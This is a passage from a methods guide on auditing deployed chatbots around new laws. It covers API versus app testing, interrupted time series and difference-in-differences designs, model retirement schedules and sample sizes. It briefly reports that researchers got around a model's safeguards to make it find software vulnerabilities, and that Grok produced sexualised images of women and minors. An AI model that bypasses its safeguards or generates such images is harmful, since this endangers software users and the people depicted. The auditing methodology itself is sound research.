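As a compromise, auditors could test through the API, measure once how far the app differs, and correct for that difference in later rounds. This would work if the difference were small, or at least steady.

The most careful comparison so far is *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), by Wang, Baumann and colleagues. They matched seven chatbot configurations from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest API models and gave both nine standard tests. They asked each question five times through the chatbot and five times through the API, sending the paired requests within seconds of each other so that an update was unlikely to come between them. The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and its results were slightly more consistent.

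The gap between API and app scores varies widely from test to test, so an auditor can't estimate an app's score by subtracting the average gap of 3.4 points from the API score. On WinoGrande, which asks a model to work out what an ambiguous word refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94 per cent through the API and 75 per cent in the app. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly better in the app.

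Wang and colleagues also tried to imitate the apps through the API. Adding publicly circulating copies of the apps' system prompts reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (This average is larger because it ignores the direction of each gap. It covers only five of the seven configurations.) Changing the temperature and the amount of reasoning did not explain the gap either. As in the McGill audit, nobody outside the companies could confirm that both routes led to the same model.

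The gap between API and website results can also change between audit rounds. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave it an average of 75 through the API and 72 on the website. In February 2026, the API average was still 75, but the website average had fallen to 5.5, with 13 of 15 runs returning a bare zero. Scarso and colleagues think the zeros were a malfunction rather than an assessment of the claim. An auditor who saw similar scores from both in November and then tested only the API would have reported no change in February.

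Even the direction of the gap is hard to predict, so an auditor cannot assume that the app is safer than the API. In the same February round, Gemini 3 Pro rated the claim more than 20 points higher on the website than through the API. Kirgis and colleagues found much more harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API than in the app, but little difference for GPT-5. OpenAI had described the API aliases they tested as matching its app. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models showed less hostility on psychological questionnaires when they answered through the API.

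Testing the app with a new account still misses any effect of a user's history. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 800 people put the same questions to ChatGPT or Gemini from their own accounts, where the chatbot might draw on earlier conversations or searches. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 per cent of the time through the API but 35 per cent of the time in people's accounts. Steel and colleagues used new accounts to reduce this influence, which makes rounds easier to compare, but the results may not hold for someone who has confided in a chatbot for months.

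### Making the choice and recording it

The auditor should start from the sentence the audit is meant to support, and choose the object accordingly:

- "Users are better protected than before the law." Test the app in both rounds, from the same region and with the same type of account.
- "The provider changed this model." Test a dated version through the provider's own API.
- "Developers who use this name now get safer answers." Test the alias, and note which model each response names.
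- "This model behaves in this way, and anyone can check." Test open weights on a machine the auditor controls.

For a law on consumer products, the app should be the main object, even though it is the hardest to repeat. Putting some of the same questions to the closest dated version through the API, on the same days, helps narrow down why the app's answers change. If the dated version's answers do not change, the cause probably lies in the app's instructions, filters or choice of model, which is still a broad range but much narrower than testing the app alone would give. The API requests should go directly to the provider. Scarso and colleagues abandoned OpenRouter after its results differed from the providers' own by up to 10 points.

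Some auditors won't be able to test the app at scale, because testing by hand takes too long or the terms of service restrict automated use. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, discuss building a copy of the chatbot from its underlying model and instructions. A copy is faster and probably cheaper to test, and it allows more questions, but they warn that the results may not match the real product. Auditors who test a copy should present the result as a finding about the copy. Cost need not prevent auditors from testing the app itself, though. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on outside API services for their whole audit and ran the app tests through free accounts.

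Whichever object the auditor chooses, the second round depends on a record of exactly what the first one tested:

| Item | Through an API | In an app |
|---|---|---|
| Name requested | The exact model name sent | The model chosen in the menu, or "default" |
| Name returned | The model named in the response | The model the app shows for that answer |
| Date | Date, time and time zone | The same |
| Region | Location of the connection and any regional service chosen | Country of the account and of the connection |
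| Account type | Usage tier, and any broker | Free or paid plan, and whether the account is new |
| Settings | System prompt, temperature, reasoning level and tools | Language, memory, web search and personal instructions |

The auditor needs the model name returned with every answer, because the testing itself can change which model responds. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes* (2026), paying ChatGPT users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got the smaller GPT-5.4 mini instead. An auditor who sends too many questions in one sitting may finish the round on a different model. If the app shows no name, the auditor should record that rather than guess.

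## Designing a before-and-after study of a law

The simplest design is one round of tests before the law takes effect and one after. The difference between the two shows how much the system changed, but not how much of that change the law caused. The law's effect is the difference between how the system behaves after the law and how it would have behaved at the same point without it. Nobody can observe how the system would have behaved without the law, so the auditor has to estimate it.

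Chatbots change a great deal without any new law, so a simple before-and-after comparison can hide a law's effect. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) put 65 legal cases to 23 models and collected 26,910 responses. By the study's criteria, 58.4 per cent contained legal advice of the kind that courts reserve for licensed attorneys, and newer models gave such advice significantly more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state bans chatbots from giving such advice, and the share of responses containing it rises from 55 to 60 per cent between two rounds. If the share would have reached 75 per cent without the ban, the ban prevented most of the increase.

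### Repeated rounds before and after

One solution is to run several rounds before the law and several after, a design called an interrupted time series. The auditor fits a line to the earlier rounds, extends it past the law's date and checks whether the later rounds depart from it. The usual equation is

y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the refusal rate in round t, and T is the first round under the law. D(t) is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The coefficient a is the starting level, b is the trend before the law, c is any immediate jump at T, and d is any change in the trend from then on. The term e(t) is random variation.

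In an invented example, six monthly rounds before a law give refusal rates of 50, 52, 54, 56, 58 and 60 per cent, and three rounds after it give 70, 72 and 74. The average rose by 17 points, from 55 to 72. But refusals were already rising by 2 points a month and would have reached 62 per cent in the first month of the law anyway, so the jump is only 8 points. The auditor needs more than two rounds before the law to check that the trend is straight, because a straight line fits any two points.

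Frequent rounds also help an auditor recognise unusual days. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot configurations score the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions, from −5 to +5, and 15 possible reforms, from 1 to 5. Each configuration answered the same questions twice a day for 30 days. On five days between 15 and 21 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers. At its highest effort setting, it scored 14 per cent of the presidential actions as zero on those days, compared with 0.2 per cent from 22 September onwards. If a law on political neutrality had taken effect on 22 September, an auditor with only one round before that date and one after could have concluded that the law made the chatbot less neutral. The daily record shows that the neutral answers were a brief departure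 from the chatbot's usual scores.

A lasting change is harder to interpret. On 27 September, Vasilyev's account moved to a new version of Mistral's chat service. The chatbot's average confidence in its scores for presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale and stayed low for the rest of the month. If a law had taken effect that day, an auditor could have mistaken the drop for its effect. More rounds would not have separated the two causes, because both changes would have happened at once. A second account might have helped, since Mistral moved its users in phases. If two accounts in the same country change on different dates, a law that took effect on a single date is a less likely cause.

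These coincidences are common enough to plan for. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Vasilyev notes that it found gradual drift and abrupt changes, some of them unexplained. *Changing Tunes* followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, using 200 questions on political topics. The models' answers drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out.

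### Difference-in-differences

The auditor can deal with many of these coincidences by also measuring something that the law does not cover but that other influences affect in much the same way. This is the comparison group, and the method is called difference-in-differences. The auditor subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the regulated behaviour:

estimated effect = (regulated after − regulated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

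A hypothetical law requires chatbots to refuse one kind of request. The auditor tests both that kind and a similar kind that the law doesn't mention.

| Invented refusal rates | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated request | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| Similar unregulated request | 58% | 73% | +15 points |
| Estimated effect of the law | | | +10 points |

Refusals of the regulated request rose by 25 points, but refusals of the other request, which no law required, also rose by 15. The auditor therefore attributes the remaining 10 points to the law.

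This estimate is correct only if refusals of both requests would have risen by the same amount without the law, which statisticians call the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can test it directly, but earlier rounds can make it more or less believable. If the regulated request's refusal rate was 2 points higher than the other's in every earlier round, a jump in that gap to 12 points is good evidence that something affected the regulated request specifically. If the gap had already been growing by 4 points a round, from −6 to −2 to 2, the auditor should have expected a gap of 6 points in the next round, and the estimate falls from 10 points to 6.

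The assumption can also fail because the law affects the comparison group. A provider that has to block one kind of request may install a broad filter that also blocks similar requests. Suppose that, without the law, refusals of both requests would have risen by only 10 points, and that the new filter added 5 points to refusals of the unregulated request. The true effect on the regulated request is then 15 points, but the calculation still gives 10. The calculation can instead overstate the effect if the provider moves its safety staff to the regulated behaviour and neglects the rest.

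The auditor should also choose a comparison behaviour with a starting rate close to that of the regulated one, as in the example. If the chatbot already refuses 95 per cent of the unregulated requests, that rate can't rise by 15 points.

This estimate is noisier than a simple before-and-after difference because it combines four measured rates instead of two. With 200 independent attempts behind each rate in the example, the standard deviation is 4.3 points for the 25-point rise and 6.4 points for the 10-point estimate, so the 10-point result could well be due to chance. With 1,000 attempts behind each rate, the estimate's standard deviation falls to 2.8 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

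Even a million attempts would not rule out the possibility that something else in the service changed between the rounds. To judge how unusual the result is, the auditor can run a placebo test, calculating the law's "effect" on each unregulated behaviour as if the law had covered it. If these estimates are similar to the original one, the original is little evidence that the law had an effect. If the regulated behaviour has the most extreme estimate of 20, the chance of that happening by luck alone is about one in 20. With only nine comparison behaviours, that chance can't be lower than one in ten, so it helps to include many of them in the first round.

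### Finding a comparison group

Other countries seem the natural comparison group. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this design to study what happened when a petition website added an AI writing tool. It compared petitions from the United States, Great Britain and Canada with petitions from Australia, after checking that their wording and success had followed similar trends before the tool arrived. It also estimated the effect week by week, measured against the week before the website began trials of the tool, so that the trials would not affect the baseline.

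For a law on chatbots, a comparison with another country works only if the provider makes the required changes just in the country that passed the law. If it serves the same version everywhere, users in both countries get the change, and subtracting one country's change from the other's gives zero even when the law has worked perfectly. Before relying on another country, the auditor should test from both places and look for signs that the provider treats them separately, such as different filters or release dates.

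Unregulated behaviours of the same product are often a better comparison because a new model or a busy server affects them at the same time as the regulated behaviour. The auditor can make the comparison closer by writing pairs of requests that differ only in the feature the law mentions. The main danger is that a broad filter also affects the unregulated behaviours, so it helps to include some that are similar to the regulated one and some that are not. If refusals rise sharply for regulated requests, somewhat less for similar ones and not at all for unrelated topics, an overly broad filter is a likely explanation.

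Testing providers that the law doesn't cover can reveal an industry-wide trend, such as chatbots becoming more cautious. But if one of these providers launches a new model between the two rounds and the regulated provider does not, the comparison will mix the law's effect with the effect of that launch. Providers the law doesn't cover may also be smaller or sell a different kind of product, and some will copy the new safeguards because they expect the law to cover them next.

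A fixed open-weight model, run on the auditor's own machine, is an excellent check on the measurement. Its files and software stay the same, so a change in its score can't come from a real change in the model. If its measured refusal rate rises from 50 to 56 per cent, by more than chance would explain, the likely cause is the auditor's own instrument, such as the program that classifies the answers. But the model is a poor comparison group. Commercial services are also affected by influences other than the law, and a frozen model isn't exposed to them, so it can't show what effect they would have had.

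The auditor should choose the comparison group and publish the choice before the second round. Otherwise the auditor could easily try several groups and keep the one that produces the most striking result.

### Early compliance and overlapping events

Providers often know about a law long before it takes effect. California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *California passes first U.S. law regulating AI companion chatbots* (2025). That left providers 80 days to prepare. An auditor who ran the "before" round in December might have measured systems that already complied and so underestimated the law's effect.

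The first round should come before providers have a strong reason to prepare, which may mean before the legislature votes, because later rounds can't make up for a missed baseline. For Canada's Bill C-34, the McGill audit could serve as an early baseline because it appeared two weeks after the bill. Further rounds after the vote, after the signature and after the law takes effect can show when the change happened.

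Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) faced both problems when they studied the TAKE IT DOWN Act in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. This US law made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. The study examined what people posted online, not how a model behaved, but an auditor of language models would face the same problems.

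They counted weekly posts on three websites over 48 weeks and compared the sections for deepfakes with sections for other sexual material. For each deepfake section they built a synthetic control, an average of the other sections weighted to match the deepfake section's activity before the law. They used any gap between the two after the law as the estimate of its effect. The law did not seem to reduce the posts. On one site, Website A, the deepfake section received on average 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control, the most extreme result among 27 sections in the placebo test.

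The timing makes the result harder to interpret. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a major site for such images, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could not separate the two events and treated them as one. On Website A, the gap had also begun to open in mid-March, around the deadline for a duty under Britain's Online Safety Act. When they moved the intervention date from 28 April to 16 March, the average gap hardly changed, at 763 posts a week. The increase therefore holds for either date, but they could not tell whether people had anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one.

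The comparison sections do not rule out better image generators as an explanation. If generators improved during 2025, deepfakes would have become easier to make but most other material on the sites would not, so the deepfake sections could have grown faster even without either law. An auditor of chatbots has the same problem whenever the regulated behaviour depends on an ability that is improving faster than the abilities that the comparison behaviours depend on.

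### When a new version is how the provider complies

An auditor who tests the same version before and after the law will miss the effect they want to measure if the provider complied by releasing a new model. Keeping the version fixed is still useful for many purposes, because any difference then can't come from a new model.

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot app runs on version A, which refuses 60 per cent of the requests that a new law regulates. After the law takes effect, the provider trains version B to refuse 85 per cent, moves all the app's users to it, and keeps A available to developers for another six months. An auditor who tests A before and after the law takes effect measures 60 per cent both times and reports that the law had no effect, while an auditor who tests the app finds a rise of 25 percentage points.

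The second auditor is right that users' protection changed, but has not shown that the law caused all 25 points of the change. The provider might have released B anyway, and B might have been more cautious for commercial reasons. The auditor still needs a comparison group to estimate the law's effect. If the app's refusals of similar unregulated requests rose by 15 points, the estimate is again 10 points, and it now includes the effect of anything the provider built into the new model for the law.

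Which change to measure depends on the question:

- For the law's whole effect on users, measure the total change in the product, including any new version, and subtract the change in a comparison group.
- To learn whether the provider altered a model that was already on the market, test that version in both rounds. This result leaves out compliance through a new model.
- To learn how the provider complied, do both.

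An auditor who does both can later separate the part of a change in the rates due to the new version from the part due to how the provider serves it. Neither part can automatically be attributed to the law. The rates alone also can't show why the provider released a model, so the auditor should collect release notes, public statements and any plans the provider published before the law. If the provider had announced the same safeguard a year earlier, the law may have changed only the safeguard's timing.

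A product can differ from the model version it is named after, even without a new release. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has filters that send some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone and a "practical" score that included refusals and the older model's answers. In one set of ten tests, the older model took over on about 8 per cent of tasks. If a law led Anthropic to widen the filters, the practical score would change but the pure score would not.

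### What researchers have shown so far

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have isolated a law's effect on a deployed language model. The nearest example comes from AI Watchman, which asks language models the same questions every week. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication. Refusals returned to their usual level a week later.

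The timing is suggestive, and Metaxa and Engler think such changes may reflect decisions inside a company, but they say the data cannot prove a causal link. One reason for caution is that the bill was about medication, not chatbots. Another is that the increase had lasted only about a week, even though the bill later passed. The project also tracks hundreds of topics, so some will change during a relevant political debate by coincidence. A placebo test could show how often refusals on other topics jump by as much in an ordinary week.

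Comparing models from countries with different laws can't isolate the effect of those laws. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and explains that developers in different countries also use different training data, designs and methods of shaping a model's behaviour. China requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power or national unity, but a higher refusal rate among Chinese models could also reflect these other differences. The overall difference in political refusals also depended heavily on which models the study included.

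Their stronger evidence comes from changing one detail of a request while keeping the model the same. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse help with a political activity in China than with the identical activity in a foreign or fictional country. General caution can't fully explain this, since a merely cautious model should refuse at similar rates whichever country is named. The comparison doesn't show whether the rules, the training data or the developer's own choices caused the difference. An auditor could send such pairs of requests before and after a new rule takes effect. A gap that opened after the rule would be much better evidence of the rule's effect than a gap measured once.

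*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, comes somewhat closer to a before-and-after study by comparing successive generations of models from the same company. But newer models also differ in size and design, and the study says it cannot establish that regulation caused the changes between generations.

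Three other cases are useful for testing the design, although none of them measures the effect of a new law on a language model.

### Face analysis services after a public audit

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent their results to the companies in December and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and published the comparison in 2019. They wanted to know whether public criticism had led to improvements, but a study of a law would have much the same structure.

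All three companies had released new versions of their services, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Retesting the 2017 versions would not have shown any of this improvement.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The two companies' error rates for darker-skinned women were 31.4 and 22.5 per cent, considerably worse than those of the three named companies. Amazon and Kairos cannot serve as a comparison group, because a difference-in-differences estimate needs error rates for both groups before and after, and nobody had run the same test on these two in 2017. They might have improved just as quickly from an even worse start, or not improved at all.

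The lighter-skinned men in the photographs cannot provide the missing comparison either. The services' error rates on them fell by at most 0.3 points, but those rates were already close to zero and had little room to fall.

The best evidence that the audit influenced the companies comes from outside the error rates. IBM and Microsoft explicitly referred to the audit when they announced their updates. The researchers had also not shared their photographs with the companies, so the companies could not simply have trained on the test set, although the published paper explained how to assemble a similar one. This evidence is persuasive, but it does not show how much the companies would have improved without the audit. The researchers could have answered that question much better by making a few more requests in 2017.

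### Grok in January 2026

At the end of 2025, users of X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make people in photographs appear undressed. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, collected about 20,000 images that Grok generated on X between 25 December and 1 January. According to its report *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 53 per cent of the images showed people in minimal attire. On 13 and 14 January the share was below 10 per cent, according to its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

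The fall is far too large to dismiss as chance, but a great deal happened between the two measurements:

| Date in January 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 | French authorities open an investigation |
| 5 | AI Forensics publishes its first results |
| 8 | The European Commission extends an order to preserve documents about Grok |
| 9 | X limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 12 | Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
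| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation |

No statistical method can determine how much each of these events contributed to the fall, because they came within days of one another and X is a single service. An auditor could reasonably say that Grok's output on X changed during a period of intense public and official pressure, but crediting any one regulator would go well beyond the evidence.

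The measurement also depends on who was using Grok. AI Forensics measured the share of images that showed minimal attire, not how often Grok produced such an image when asked. Verified users generated 22 per cent of the images before X restricted access and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose that 10 per cent of verified users' images had always shown minimal attire. For the original average to be 53 per cent, the share among other users' images must have been about 65 per cent. Removing those users would lower the average from 53 to 10 per cent even if Grok responded to requests exactly as before.

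That is an extreme case, and AI Forensics thinks X introduced some safeguards. Comparing only verified users in both periods would help separate the two explanations. Sending the same lawful test requests on both dates would be even better, because the publicity may also have changed what people asked for.

The company's announcement date would have been a poor guide to when the change happened. Desmarais, in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, dates X's statement about new safeguards to 14 January, and AI Forensics dates it to 15 January, but the share had already fallen by then. An auditor who tested on 13 and 16 January could have concluded that the new safeguards made little difference.

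Grok's separate website and app would make a flawed comparison group for X, even though AI Forensics says that the EU's Digital Services Act covered X but not them. They remained permissive in mid-January, when AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It is therefore doubtful that xAI had removed the ability to make such images from all its products. But AI Forensics had no equivalent sample from December to compare these conversations with, and users who could no longer get such images on X may have moved to the website. If so, the restrictions on X also increased the number of images made on the website, and subtracting the change there from the change on X would exaggerate the effect on X. An auditor interested in victims would have to count the images from both.

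### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected organisations. The order required Anthropic to keep both from foreign nationals. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A comparison between American and foreign users would therefore have found no difference, even though the order had caused both groups to lose access.

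The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new safety classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic announced no change to the underlying model, and its general policy is to keep a model's weights fixed as long as its name stays the same.

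Here, Anthropic made the change in the filter, so an auditor would have detected it by testing the same model name before and after, but not by examining only the weights. The result would also have depended on how the auditor counted blocked requests. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered them, but developers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up the same fallback. The days without service need a separate entry, because an unavailable model produces no harmful answers but has not become safer.

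Within Fable 5, questions about history or cooking would make a safer comparison group than harmless coding questions, because they should rarely trigger a filter for cyberattacks. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding questions. The government had no objection to those questions, so the extra blocking is a side effect of the law, and subtracting it would hide part of the change. Testing Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, could have shown whether Anthropic was tightening its filters across all its models.

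Outside auditors had only three days to collect a baseline, and hardly anyone could have known they needed one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, was able to test both the old and the new safeguards.

The order's effect on availability is clear, because Anthropic says it suspended the models to comply. Its effect on the classifier is less certain. Anthropic developed the classifier while working with the government to restore access, but it also says it updates its classifiers as it learns of new ways around them. Without an order, the company might well have blocked Amazon's technique anyway, perhaps later or with a narrower classifier that stopped fewer harmless requests.

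## Scheduling rounds around retirement dates, notice periods and rate limits

No auditor could have planned for the order that took Fable 5 offline, but providers announce most retirements in advance. Auditors can schedule rounds around those announcements if the notice period is long enough to finish a round.

### How much notice providers give

Facchini examined the public documentation and contracts of six firms as they stood on 29 October 2026. Five develop models (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek), and the sixth, Together AI, hosts other companies' models. Facchini classified 43 passages on how the firms change and retire models. He or she did this alone with a language model's help, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have agreed.

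For generally available models, OpenAI and Mistral promise at least six months' notice before retirement, Anthropic 60 days and Together AI two to three weeks. Google states no minimum. None of these periods covers a year, the interval between Facchini's first two rounds.

None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or sets a notice period for retiring it. Google's terms let it discontinue any API at any time without liability. Providers promise notice periods only in their documentation, which they can edit whenever they like. Large customers may have negotiated better terms, which Facchini could not see.

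Facchini could compare promised and actual notice for two of the audited models, and in both cases the provider gave less than it had promised. Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411 with about three months' notice instead of six. OpenAI also gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case.

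Providers have also kept their promises, so two cases don't show that they usually break them. OpenAI gave the full six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3. Anthropic has given at least 60 days' notice in all 11 of its retirement announcements since September 2024. In the first half of 2025, it announced the retirements of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months ahead, but since December 2025 it has given between 60 and 62 days for every model.

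Google gives the least warning. Its release notes show that it launched Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and replaced it on 8 October, and they contain no earlier notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reposts Google's announcements, shows that Google has given two weeks' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, launched on 13 October.

| Model | Announced | Ends or redirects | Notice given | Promised minimum |
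|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | 6 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 27 February 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 93 days | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | 60 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days | None |
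| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None | None |

Providers can also change their plans soon after reassuring users. On 18 September, Google said the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and promised to serve them until further notice. It deprecated two of the three, Pro and Flash, 45 days later.

Google redirected these models instead of shutting them down. Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) calls this worse for developers than a shutdown. It is also worse for auditors, who may not notice the switch. Facchini notes that Google disclosed the Gemini 3.7 Flash switch in its changelog but not in the model's responses, so an auditor should read the changelog on the first and last day of every round.

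### Building the calendar

The calendar should cover everything the audit depends on, including any hosted model that scores the answers and any tools the provider supplies. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard, automatic graders and stored prompts to shut down on 30 November 2026. An auditor who kept questions or scoring rules there had to move them before the next round.

For each model, the auditor needs the earliest date on which the provider could retire it. If the provider has announced a retirement date, the auditor should use that. Anthropic also publishes a tentative "not sooner than" date for each current model, usually a year after its launch. If neither date is available, the auditor can add the provider's shortest recent notice period to today's date.

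Suppose an auditor is planning on 7 December 2026 for a law that will take effect on 1 July 2027, after a vote in March. There are four candidate models:

| Model | What the provider has announced | Earliest likely end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Shutdown on 1 April 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No date | Early March 2027, with the three months that GPT-4.1 got |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | No date | 21 December 2026, with the two weeks that Gemini 4 Argon got |
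| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not before 22 September 2027 | 22 September 2027 |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 is likely to be available both before and after the law takes effect. Even if OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Sol the full six months, the model could be unavailable by early June. The auditor should still collect baselines for the other models now, in case they last longer, but the plan must assume that successors will have replaced them by July.

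A reasonable schedule has three monthly rounds from December to February, before the vote, when providers have less reason to prepare for the law. Rounds in April and June can show whether providers complied early. Three more in July, August and early September measure behaviour under the law, and the last one finishes before the provider can retire Opus 5.5.

The auditor should also reserve enough money and staff time for an overlap run, which tests the old and new versions on the same date. The auditor should start this run as soon as the provider issues a deprecation notice. Waiting has no benefit, and starting early may leave time for a second attempt if a software error causes the first to fail.

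With Google, even starting the overlap run at the deprecation notice is too late. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out on 2 September, which left 36 days to test it alongside Gemini 3.7 Flash, but an auditor who waited for the notice had no time to do so. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon overlap for 35 days, but only the last 14 come after the notice. For providers that promise little or no notice, the auditor should therefore start the overlap run when a likely successor is released.

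OpenAI and Anthropic email retirement notices to customers who are actively using a model, so an auditor who tests it twice a year may miss them. OpenAI also includes a shutdown date in its machine-readable list of models, which a small program can check every day. Sending each model a few requests between rounds may also help auditors keep access, since Google restricted Gemini 2.5 to accounts that had actively used it. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* estimates that even hourly one-token requests to GPT-4.1 cost only about $0.14 a year.

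A model sometimes stays available longer through another supplier. Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as supported on 16 November, more than five weeks after Google had redirected requests for it on its developer API. But the two routes may use different filters or settings, so an auditor who wants to rely on the second route later should include it in the first round.

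### How many answers each round needs

The number of answers depends on the smallest change the auditor wants to be able to detect. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The usual formula for the number of independent answers in each round is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the audit's power, its chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, at 80 per cent. With rates of 0.5 and 0.6, n is about 385. Detecting a rise of only 5 points would take roughly four times as many answers.

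Answers to the same question are not independent, however. If a model refuses one question 19 times, the twentieth attempt will probably be a refusal too and adds little information. Statisticians measure this with the within-question correlation, ρ. At 0, two answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions. At 1, the model always answers a given question the same way, so repeats add nothing. The auditor multiplies 385 by the design effect:

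design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of times the auditor asks each question. With 20 repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The round then needs about 4,000 calls to learn as much as 385 independent answers would provide.

Asking more questions fewer times is much more efficient:

| Repeats per question | Design effect | Questions | Calls per round |
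|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 289 | 578 |
| 5 | 3 | 231 | 1,155 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 212 | 2,120 |
| 20 | 10.5 | 203 | 4,060 |

With the same correlation and fewer than 193 questions, no number of repeats would be enough under this formula. An auditor who sends each of 50 questions a thousand times will know very precisely how the model answers those 50, but not how it handles that kind of request in general.

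In Facchini's audit, each round on one business pitch had 5,400 calls but only 36 founder names. If the calls had been independent, the smallest detectable change in the advantage a model gave founders from elite universities would have been 0.10 standard deviations. After allowing for the repeated names, it was 0.18. For the effects of a founder's origin, with only six names per group, the threshold rose from about 0.16 to between 0.26 and 0.35. The audit could have detected smaller changes by using more names, but more repeats would hardly have helped.

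The totals in the table are conservative if both rounds use the same questions, because the auditor can then compare each question with itself and remove the effect of some questions provoking more refusals than others. The number of calls needed then depends on how much the change in refusals varies between questions. If refusals rise by 10 points on average and the changes have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, about 70 questions asked five times each would be enough, or 350 calls. But the auditor can't know these figures in advance, and in the McGill audit some categories improved while others got worse, so it is safer to budget for the totals in the table.

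A study of a law usually also needs a comparison group. This makes each round about four times as large, because the round has to measure two kinds of request and each rate needs about twice as many answers to offset the extra noise. A round then takes about 4,600 calls with five repeats per question, or about 16,000 with 20.

### How long a round takes

The auditor finds a round's minimum duration by dividing the number of calls by each limit on the account and taking the longest result. Suppose one account allows 20 requests a minute and at most 500 a day, and another allows 240 a minute with no daily cap.

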